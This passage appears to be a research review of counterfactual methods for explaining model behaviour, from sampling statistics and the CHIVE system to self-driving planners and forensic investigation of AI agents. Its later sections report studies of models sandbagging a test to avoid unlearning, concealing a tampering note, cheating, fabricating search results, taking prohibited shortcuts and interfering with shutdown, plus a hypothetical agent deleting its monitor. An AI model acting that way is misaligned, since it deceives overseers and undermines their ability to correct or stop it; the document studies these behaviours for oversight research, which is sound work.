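The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the edit does nothing and an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| Original rate | Rate after the edit | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
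| 80% | 30% | 12 |
| 80% | 60% | 79 |
| 9% | 1% | 113 |
| 3% | 1% | 766 |

Ten runs are thus barely enough for a very large change, and even 100 are too few for most changes in rare behaviour.

Testing many words makes false explanations more likely. Suppose a ten-word headline leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time and masking any one word makes no difference. Each masked version has a 17% chance of producing four or fewer such articles in ten runs, which the search would record as an explanation. The chance of at least one false explanation among the ten words is 84%. If the headline leads to right-leaning articles 80% of the time, that chance falls to 6%. An investigator can guard against this by testing each proposed explanation again on a new, larger sample.

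### Comparing an edit with a harmless rewording

More runs can rule out chance, but a model may also react to any change in wording, regardless of its meaning. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about individual patients. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who tried only the gender swap might have concluded that the model was particularly sensitive to gender.

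Yang and colleagues propose comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. The shares should match because a larger paraphrase can change a model's answer more often. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a small Llama model changed its answer 6% of the time when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% when it altered 60%.

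They then repeated an earlier study that had found clinical advice from language models to be sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than that of a paraphrase, and all 5 involved more colourful language and the smaller of two models. Running each prompt repeatedly would not have revealed the problem, because 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than random sampling could explain, but 12 of those did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

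The method can still detect real effects. When a model had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, changing the person's gender to female made "professor" slightly but clearly less likely. However, a paraphrase may change the meaning of a medical case, which makes the test too strict, and the repeated study used only 100 cases. So the lack of a significant result doesn't prove that gender had no effect.

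Comparing gender edits with paraphrases is the right way to test a general claim that a model is especially sensitive to gender. The comparison matters less for a particular patient. If the model reliably gives one diagnosis when the prompt describes her as a woman and another when it describes her as a man, her diagnosis depended on the gender stated in the prompt, even if some paraphrases would also have changed it.

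### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

It takes much less work to ask the model what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, on tasks small enough that every possible case could be checked. The models had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had two to four features and between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases.

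The researchers first collected a model's prediction for every case, so they knew where its answers changed. They then asked the model to revise each case to get the other answer from itself, and looked up its prediction for the revised case. They could also measure how much larger each revision was than the smallest change that would have changed the answer.

The revisions nearly always changed the answer, but they were far too large. All of o3's revisions worked, but they overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of 16% of the full width of the dataset for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest possible house in 46% of cases. Such an explanation reveals very little about how the model values houses.

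When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of revisions that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of revisions were the nearest counterfactual, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

To find out why the revisions failed, Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces from one of the models trained to reason at length. They found no attempt to predict the model's own answer, and the traces often described the prediction as if some other model were making it. Explicit instructions to predict its own behaviour raised the model's success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Unstable predictions did not explain the failures, because 91.4% of one model's failed revisions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Poor distance measurement is also an unlikely cause in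 the models trained to reason at length, which could measure distances almost perfectly.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from the LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to reverse their own classifications of film reviews and short descriptions by making minimal edits to the texts. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 3% for the smallest LLaMA model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. Across both tasks, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

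Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Anyone can reverse the verdict on a film review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", but finding the price at which a model's answer about a house changes requires knowledge of that particular model. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how similar each edited text was to the original, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

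Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the words behind their answer before editing the text. The edits were then usually smaller and better matched the words people had marked as evidence, but they did not reliably succeed more often. For the largest Qwen model, the success rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. An explanation can therefore become more convincing to people even as it becomes less reliable about the model's behaviour.

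### CHIVE

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in a language model and uses edited prompts to look for its causes. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour in a single reply.
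3. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new replies, and another model uses the same yes-or-no question to count how many show the behaviour.
4. An independent judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. For the data used in tests, the researchers average five such scores and keep investigations that reach 8.

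The judge is independent in that it reviews the experiments separately, but it is also Claude Opus 4.6, so it may overlook the same things as the investigator.

In one investigation, the prompt came from a user who had asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. A function in the script, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

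| Version of the prompt | Replies with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with the names max and min | 87% |
| Names changed to a and b | 3% |
| Only max renamed, to a | 17% |
| Only min renamed, to offset | 7% |
| Names changed to upper and lower | 57% |
| Comment added on what max and min really do | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

Renaming either parameter prevents most of the errors, so each name is an irreducible set by itself. The investigator concluded that names suggesting a range lead Gemma to make errors.

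Karvonen and colleagues treat the percentages as ground truth, and anyone who can run Gemma can check them by making the same edit and counting the errors. They don't treat the conclusion as ground truth, since it is a language model's generalisation from a handful of edits and may leave out a cause or be partly wrong. Gemma may instead have learned from similar code that functions with names like these return numbers between two limits, which would lead to the same mistake. The edits in the table fit both explanations, and the percentages are accurate either way. The researchers also tried using a language model to judge whether explanations were correct, but found it unreliable because explanations often named something close to the tested cause but not quite the same.

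The measurements can also be wrong, because a model does the counting and there are many ways to make an edit such as "remove this character from the story". When another model repeated the edits from their descriptions, about 90% of the results replicated.

To allow for sampling noise, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect only if it moved by at most 15. They discard edits that fall in between. With 30 replies to each version and rates near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, so chance could easily produce a change of 15 points but is very unlikely to produce one of 50.

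### Predicting the effect of an edit

These results let researchers test explanations by whether they help someone predict what a model would do with a different input, a standard known as counterfactual simulatability. For example, if the parameter names cause Gemma's mistake, a reader who knows this should predict that renaming them will help.

Karvonen and colleagues used the test to evaluate tools that read a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. A predictor model received the original conversation and a description of an edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, which answers questions about the activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; and a sparse autoencoder,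 which breaks them down into labelled features.

The table shows how well three predictors did on 1,294 claims about Gemma. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the predictor gave every edit that changed the behaviour a higher probability than every edit that did not.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
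| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls, or having another model spend a night improving the instructions, made no difference.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. They could also mislead the predictor. When a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's description had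 Gemma thinking of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

A model's visible reasoning can mislead in a similar way. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs and, in its reasoning, attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

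### What the negative result covers

The test stands in for situations where people most need tools that read activations. Anyone who can make the edit can run it and doesn't need a prediction. The tools are more useful when no clean edit exists, for example when investigators want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. In their summary on Anthropic's blog, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours CHIVE finds are fairly simple, and that more sophisticated behaviour may leave clearer traces in the activations. They still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

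In a comment posted with the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers points out that the test favours methods based on inputs and outputs, because every correct answer comes from an edit to the prompt. The researcher still considers the test fair and became less confident in the tools. This seems right, because a tool could have helped by showing that Qwen was paying unusual attention to a show's position in the list. If a tool can't find causes that are easy to check, there is also less reason to trust it with causes that are hard to check.

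### Training models to predict their own changes

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and a possible edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. They did this with Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

They then tested the models on a kind of edit absent from the training data. A user had asked whether someone in an online post had behaved badly and had added their own opinion, and the model had agreed. The task was to predict whether the model's answer would have changed without the user's opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted yes, which was right half the time. After training, it was right about 86% of the time. The larger model improved only from 50% to about 55%, because it still rarely predicted yes. On new CHIVE investigations, both trained models did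 about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

This improvement doesn't seem to come from any special insight the models have into themselves. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on data about themselves and each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictor models but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently described specific edits that often would not have had the stated effect.

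## Investigations that tested rival explanations of an incident

A self-driving test car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator in the driver's seat assumed the cone was the reason, but the car stopped again after researchers removed the cone. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) reports that the experimental planning software was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist.

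These investigations start from an incident, often with an obvious suspected cause. King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise now we know why they crash* points out that failure statistics can estimate how likely another failure is but can't explain a particular one, so they are of limited use here.

### The stopped vehicle that wasn't there

Tomov, who works for the self-driving car company Motional, studied the cone case with colleagues there and at MIT. Their paper (Kenny, Tomov, Shah and others, *Nature*, September 2026) presents a method called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net.

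The car's planner is a neural network that condenses data from cameras and laser scanners into a summary of the scene and then calculates a path. CW-Net sits between these two stages and turns the summary into scores for concepts people understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The final stage must base the path on those scores. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* adds that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes and designed it to imitate the original planner's decisions. In benchmarks, its driving performance differed from the original's by less than 1%.

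Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it, but not what else was responsible. The network's score for a stopped vehicle was high at the cone, so one possible explanation is that the car stopped for a vehicle that wasn't there. The score doesn't explain why the network detected a vehicle on an empty stretch of road, which Tomov attributes to its training data. A further test would be to set the score to zero at the same spot and see whether the planner drives on.

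Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, describes how the researchers tested an explanation for a stop near a passenger pick-up area. The display showed a raised score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver changed the car's position relative to the parked vehicles, the score fell and the car drove on, which supported the explanation suggested by the display.

The most serious problem appeared when the car was behaving well. It consistently stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account, but the "close to cyclist" score stayed near zero. Either the planner was not responding to the cyclist, or CW-Net, which was relatively poor at detecting bicycles, had failed to detect the planner's response. Further analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had stopped the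 car.

The explanations are guaranteed to reflect what determines the path only when CW-Net is part of the planner. The original planner has no layer of named concepts, and two systems can drive almost identically for different reasons. Researchers therefore have to infer why the original would stop at the cone from a system that closely imitates it.

The researchers also tested whether the concept scores help people predict the car's behaviour. On a private track, the scores helped safety drivers predict what the car would do in surprising situations. In larger online studies, experts and lay people watched recordings of real driving in Las Vegas with different amounts of information about the concepts. This information significantly improved their predictions, most of all when the car's behaviour contradicted people's first guess, as it had at the cone.

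Predicting a car's next move is a good test of whether someone understands the car, but watching a recording is easier than supervising a moving car. Researchers still have to show that drivers would get the information early enough to intervene reliably, according to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026).

### Investigating why an AI agent did something

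A similar problem arises with AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as editing files or sending email. Suppose a company catches its coding agent deleting the software that monitors it. The agent may have been trying to escape oversight, or it may have thought the software was slowing the system down. If it was confused, a rule that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough, but an agent that was deliberately evading oversight would look for a way round the rule.

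*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It classes a harmful action as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. The post lists ten cases of alarming behaviour for which researchers later found a more innocent explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after reading defamatory material about its developer, Anthropic. It turned out that the model had taken the material for an attempt to manipulate it, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts.

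Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) developed a protocol for such investigations by practising on open models in invented situations. They first read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, across many runs, and list possible motives. They then change the prompt or the files in a way that should affect the behaviour under one motive but not another. Finally, they check whether other methods, with different weaknesses, support the same conclusion. *Model Incrimination*, a paper that applies the approach to six test environments, uses agreement between methods as its standard of evidence because nobody knows the true reason for a model's action.

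Reading a model's reasoning is a good way to find hypotheses about its behaviour, but it doesn't confirm them reliably. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted text favouring a different action into models' reasoning. Models always switched to the inserted action when they had no strong preference yet, but only 62.5% of the time when their choice was nearly settled. Written reasoning can therefore influence what a model does, but sentences written after the choice is nearly settled may have had less effect on it.

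### The funding email

In the protocol's most detailed application, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company in Myanmar. According to a legal review in the company's files, its largest client, a government agency, was using the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. Kimi told the investors about this in 65% of runs. In most of the others, it improved the email without mentioning the surveillance.

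Singh, Kroiz and colleagues first ruled out some uninteresting explanations. When they replaced the surveillance material with ordinary business content, Kimi never added a warning. Kimi remarked that the situation might be a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and the disclosure rate in those runs was almost the same as in the rest.

Kimi's reasoning suggested several motives, including moral objections, legal duty, and protecting the investors or the company. It also often mentioned that nobody would check the workflow. The researchers edited the files to test each possibility.

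| Change to the files or prompt | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Surveillance of vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Sentence about the unsupervised workflow removed | 51% |
| Statement that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Statement that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Statement that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |
| Statement that disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
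| Several factors removed together | About 3% |

Removing the ethical content lowered Kimi's disclosure rate by 30 percentage points, the largest effect in the table, compared with about 10 for the legal and investor motives. More than one factor evidently contributed to disclosure, since more than a third of runs still led to it without the ethical content, and the rate approached zero only when several factors were missing at once.

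Changing only the recipient had an even larger effect. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the board, 65% of those to new investors and 56% of those to a company considering a takeover. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords.

A general objection to surveillance can't explain this pattern, since a reporter or regulator could do more about the abuse than an investor could. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues conclude that Kimi was partly trying to protect people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. The figures also fit a simpler explanation. A company's client list is relevant to a pitch to investors but has little relevance to a letter to a landlord, so Kimi may have left it out of the letter for the same reason it would leave out the sales figures.

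Changing the email's recipients from investors to landlords lowered the rate by 54 points, more than removing the ethical content did. Ethical concern was therefore the largest driver only among the motives in the table. Both conditions mattered a great deal: the files had to contain something objectionable, and the email had to go to someone with a stake in the company.

The effect of an edit also depended on the scenario. In a variant where the surveillance was used to relocate people for government building projects, a general statement that everything was lawful lowered disclosure from 62% to 33%. A statement that cited particular laws lowered it only to 46%. The researchers could not fully explain why the vaguer assurance lowered disclosure more.

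### The reasons the model gave

The researchers also had Kimi write a short justification each time it changed the email. When it disclosed the surveillance, it cited investor protection and legal compliance in at least 96% of cases each, and ethical concerns in 84%. Yet removing the ethical content reduced disclosure about three times as much as reassuring Kimi about the law or the investors did.

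The two results are compatible if Kimi had several reasons for many of the disclosures, each sufficient on its own. Kimi could then cite every reason, even though removing one might change little.

Kimi gave different answers when the researchers asked in other ways. When it had to rank five motives, it most often put human rights first, which agrees with the results of the edits. But when the researchers took 70 runs with disclosure and asked why it had wanted to tell investors in particular, it chose protecting the investors all 70 times, over using them to hold the company to account. The question offered only those two motives and "other", so the unanimous result is weak evidence of how much human rights mattered.

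The justifications were more useful for checking whether an edit had worked. After the researchers replaced surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles, the justifications no longer mentioned human rights, and the share mentioning ethical concerns fell from 84% to 26%. The edit had changed what Kimi wrote about the situation as intended, though not completely.

### Three ways an edit can mislead

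An edit may not change how the model interprets the situation. In another environment, DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that its developers would make it unlearn skills instead of deploying it if it scored above 50%. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs. Self-preservation could explain this, but so could confusion about whether the user wanted a low score, which often appeared in R1's reasoning.

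The obvious test was to add a sentence saying that the aim was to measure the model's full mathematical ability. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, but its reasoning took the new sentence into account and then gave more weight to the document about the consequences. Confusion could therefore explain more of the behaviour than this result alone suggested. Two rewrites that were more thorough, used together, reduced the rate to 4.2%, and the same changes reduced it from 31.6% to zero for OpenAI's o3.

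Singh, Kroiz and colleagues infer that both models were almost entirely confused about what the user wanted. The evidence for R1 is good because its reasoning supports the same explanation. The evidence for o3 is weaker because they could not see its full reasoning. The rewrites also presented the consequences as something the model was not meant to see, so they may have made deployment less prominent as well as clarifying the user's wishes.

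An edit can also introduce a new factor. Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model, had to identify a secret number from unreliable hints, and cheated in 76.8% of runs. To test whether evaluation pressure was responsible, the researchers presented the task as a casual guessing game, and cheating fell to 56.5%. But the model now more often described the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which gave it a different reason to cheat. The fall of 20 points therefore combines two effects that probably work in opposite directions, so evaluation pressure may account for more than 20 points.

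The third problem is that a stronger cause can hide the one under test, as in overdetermination. Changing the company's location in the funding email from Myanmar to Sweden lowered disclosure only from 65% to 59%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers then removed several stronger factors and tried again, with and without a sentence in the legal review about the failure of the company's investor materials to identify who was using the product.

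| Stronger factors already removed | Myanmar | Sweden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about the investor materials kept | 18% | 13% | 5 points |
| Sentence about the investor materials removed | 19% | 3% | 16 points |

Removing the sentence about misleading investor materials made no real difference when the company was in Myanmar, but lowered the disclosure rate from 13% to 3% when it was in Sweden. Either the Myanmar location or the misleading materials seems to have been enough to prompt some disclosures, so changing one at a time revealed little.

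The 70 disclosures at a rate of 65% suggest about 108 runs of the original version. If the other versions had as many, the 16-point difference is nearly four times its standard error, so the country almost certainly mattered once the sentence was removed. It is less certain that the country mattered *more* than before, because the 11-point gap between the two differences would have a standard error of over 6 points.

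### When independent methods agree

Each method can mislead, so Singh, Kroiz and colleagues look for agreement between methods that would fail for different reasons. Suppose three methods each have a 30% chance of supporting a false explanation. The chance that all three support it is only 2.7% if their errors are independent, but may be close to 30% if they all rely on the same misleading passage of reasoning.

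Their best example of agreement comes from another test of DeepSeek R1. R1 found a note, apparently from an earlier copy of itself, which said the copy had made an evaluation too easy to keep models out of autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the note in 46.9% of runs. If it did so only out of concern about weapons, the identity of the tamperer shouldn't matter. But when the note described tampering by a whistleblowing employee, concealment fell to 7.4%. Other models' rates fell by at most half.

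Doubt about the note appeared at similar rates in both versions, 12.2% when it came from the earlier copy and 16.6% when it came from the employee. This is evidence against the explanation that R1 simply trusted its own notes more. In a separate model's grading, R1's reasoning focused more on the note's source than the reasoning of three other models did. When the researchers had R1 regenerate its reasoning and rejected every sentence about the earlier copy's identity, concealment fell to 33.0%.

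All three methods indicate that the source of the note mattered, and the last one changes the reasoning itself, so its evidence doesn't depend on R1's account being accurate. But rejecting those sentences lowered concealment by 14 points, compared with nearly 40 for changing the source. Most of the effect must have come from something else, perhaps sentences that the filter missed.

The agreement also doesn't establish what about the earlier copy influenced R1. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues think R1 was acting to be consistent with itself, though they acknowledge that "self-consistency" still needs a more precise meaning. But the note ended with the hope that its reader would understand, and concealment fell considerably when they deleted that line, so R1 may partly have been responding to a hint about what to do.

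In the funding-email case, the graded reasoning, the justifications and the ranking of motives were not fully independent evidence, because they all consist of Kimi's own words. The researchers had also chosen the five motives that Kimi ranked. The edits deserve more weight because they measure what Kimi did.

### Testing predictions

A hypothesis can also predict how behaviour should change with conditions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a coding task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to correct many existing errors before finishing. In 13% of runs, it took a shortcut that the instructions prohibited. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned how much work the corrections would be.

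The model took the shortcut steadily less often as the number of errors to correct fell, as expected if it was avoiding effort. A gradual change like this is less likely to arise by accident than a single difference between two prompts. A rival explanation was that the model sincerely thought the errors should stay. If so, it should sometimes have recommended leaving them when asked about the task from an outsider's point of view, but it never did. Together, these results make a good case for something like laziness.

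The researchers found it harder to establish whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose how widely a reviewer would inspect its work, and expected it to prefer a narrow review if it knew it had done something wrong. Kimi never chose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the work properly. This is only weak evidence that it did not know, because it may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to cover it up.

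Investigators can test how reliable these methods are by using them on cases where the correct explanation is already known. The post proposes building two models that take the same harmful action, one deliberately and one by mistake, and checking whether investigators can tell them apart. This test would be valuable because investigators can otherwise only check whether their methods agree with each other.

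Investigators can run edited versions of a real incident only if they can reproduce the original. They need at least the full record of messages and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even these may not be enough if the agent used a website that has since changed. An incident may also have no single cause. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models in 2026 and could not identify one root cause.

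### The dispute over shutdown resistance

Researchers have argued most about rival explanations of how models behaved in a test devised by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. In the test, a model works through simple maths problems and learns partway through that requesting the next problem will shut down its machine. Some models interfered with the shutdown, which looked like an attempt to survive.

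Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for a more ordinary explanation. They attributed the models' behavior to confusion about whether finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown took priority. In their main experiments, they ran each version of a similar test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
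| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing it comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the problems are finished | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in answers early, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The instruction that achieved 100% compliance both set the priority and told Gemini to keep requesting problems. The researchers had added the second part after noticing that Gemini sometimes tried to comply by doing nothing.

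With the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs of each version. Gemini's reasoning also suggested confusion. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite an instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning included some speculation that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

Palisade's researchers later published a larger study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covering more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. How often models obeyed the instruction depended on how clear it was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, they obeyed it less often in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, than in the user's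 message.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own version of the test and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves. An instruction not to interfere with a shutdown doesn't specify what to do about the unfinished task, whereas an instruction that shutdown comes first gives it priority over the task. The two groups also largely agree on whether a survival drive explains the behaviour. ScienceAlert reports that Palisade's researchers think a drive to complete the assigned task is a more likely explanation.

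Investigations differ over whether unclear instructions explain why a model resists being turned off. Critics of the Google DeepMind analysis objected that an instruction can suppress a behaviour without revealing what produced it. A model might work out that it can't finish its task if someone turns it off, and resist for that reason unless a clear order outweighs it. The order would then stop the resistance even though the model had understood its original instructions.

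The lender with the points system shows why the objection is sound. Suppose it adds a rule to approve anyone with a guarantor. Every refused applicant who finds a guarantor now gets a loan, but this doesn't reveal that missed payments had lowered their scores by 4 points, because the new rule overrides the calculation without changing it.

Requesting the shutdown after the problems are finished is a better test because it removes the conflict without giving shutdown priority, but several explanations still predict the same results.

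| Explanation | Shutdown during the task | Shutdown given clear priority | Shutdown after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion about priorities | Some resistance | Compliance | Compliance |
| A drive to finish the task, which clear orders can outweigh | Some resistance | Compliance | Compliance |
| A strong wish to survive | Resistance | Resistance | Resistance |

The experiments are therefore good evidence against a strong wish to survive in the three models that Google DeepMind tested, but they can't distinguish between the other two explanations. One of the researchers replied to the critics that the test provided little evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation but did not rule one out.

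A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested that the models might instead be behaving as though they were still in training and a hidden grader would score them at the end. This explanation also predicts resistance during the task and compliance afterwards. The commenter expected the models to stop resisting if they were given scoring rules that clearly reward allowing a shutdown. But such an instruction would also clear up any confusion, so its success would not distinguish between the two explanations.

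A more informative experiment would give a model its goal through further training instead of the prompt. If the model still resisted shutdown, confusion about which instruction took priority could not be the reason, because it would have no conflicting instructions to misread.

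## What people infer from explanations and what they need to challenge a decision

A refused loan applicant usually has only a letter from which to decide whether to accept the refusal, change something in her life or complain. If she doubts the explanation, she usually can't run another experiment to check it, as a researcher could. Researchers have rarely checked how well people make such decisions. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, count over 350 methods for generating counterfactual explanations, and cite a survey of more than 100 in which only 21% had been tested with users.

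Some experiments measure whether explanations help people predict a model's decisions, though people who predict them well may still draw the wrong conclusions about the world. In the four experiments in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, participants saw an AI system's decisions and explanations for a series of cases, then predicted its decisions in new cases. Upadhyay and colleagues report that in another such study, people predicted better with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation, but no better than with causal explanations.

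### Office plants and salaries

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine features, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive clothes and a rented penthouse. One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

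For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people who had it to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. The first question is about prediction and the second is about causation. The answers can differ for a feature such as renting a penthouse, which is a good sign of a high salary but is unlikely to raise it.

People who saw the explanations recommended the features more strongly than either other group did (p < 0.001 for both). But they did not consider the features significantly better predictors of salary than the group that saw only the prediction did (p = 0.36). So the explanations seem to have made people treat the features as causes, and greater faith in the system's accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Recommendations for a degree or a change of sector did not differ significantly between groups,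 probably because people already thought these would help.

The effect was small, with the group accounting for about 3% of the variation. The explanation also appeared just above the questions, so some participants may have taken it as a hint about how to answer.

A second experiment, with 271 people, repeated the first with and without a warning. The warning given with explanations said that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations and not the causes of a higher salary. It significantly lowered the recommendations of people who saw explanations (p = 0.01), to a level not significantly different from that of people who saw only the prediction. With about 45 people per group, the experiment could have missed part of the effect that remained. Tešić and Hahn also reminded participants of the warning before they answered, so a single sentence in a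 refusal letter would probably have a weaker effect.

A loan applicant faces a slightly different danger, because the lender's program does respond to the entries in her file. If she changes a feature that predicts repayment but doesn't cause it, she may get the loan without becoming any better able to repay it.

### Advice that doesn't fit the person

A counterfactual explanation can also be correct about the model and still lead people to a worse plan than they could have found themselves. Upadhyay and colleagues had online participants act as career counsellors for students who had been rejected for internships. Each student's CV showed zero to five stars in each of four skills. The counsellor could choose up to four courses, each worth one extra star, from a timetable covering three semesters. The plan had to get the student accepted on reapplying as soon as possible, because the student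 was struggling to pay the rent. Participants earned a bonus of 10 cents for a successful plan that took one semester, 5 cents for two and 1 cent for three.

Every student's rejection came with an explanation. In the first experiment, this was either the closest successful CV or a ranked list of the three most important skills (credit-scoring companies call such lists reason codes). The acceptance model did not take the timetable into account. The student could complete the courses in the counterfactual in two semesters with a convenient timetable but needed three with an inconvenient one, even though a different combination of courses took only two.

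| Experiment and feedback | Accepted | Semesters, convenient timetable | Semesters, inconvenient timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1: ranked list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2: bar chart of each skill's weight | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2: ranked list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3: ranked list | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

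Each experiment included about 100 people after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks. Showing people one counterfactual did not lead to significantly more acceptances than showing them the ranked list, and when the timetable was inconvenient, it led to much slower plans. Most people who saw the counterfactual took the courses it named, while the ranked list encouraged people to look for substitutes. The model gave the top skill a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.5, so two courses in the second skill added more to the score than one in the first.

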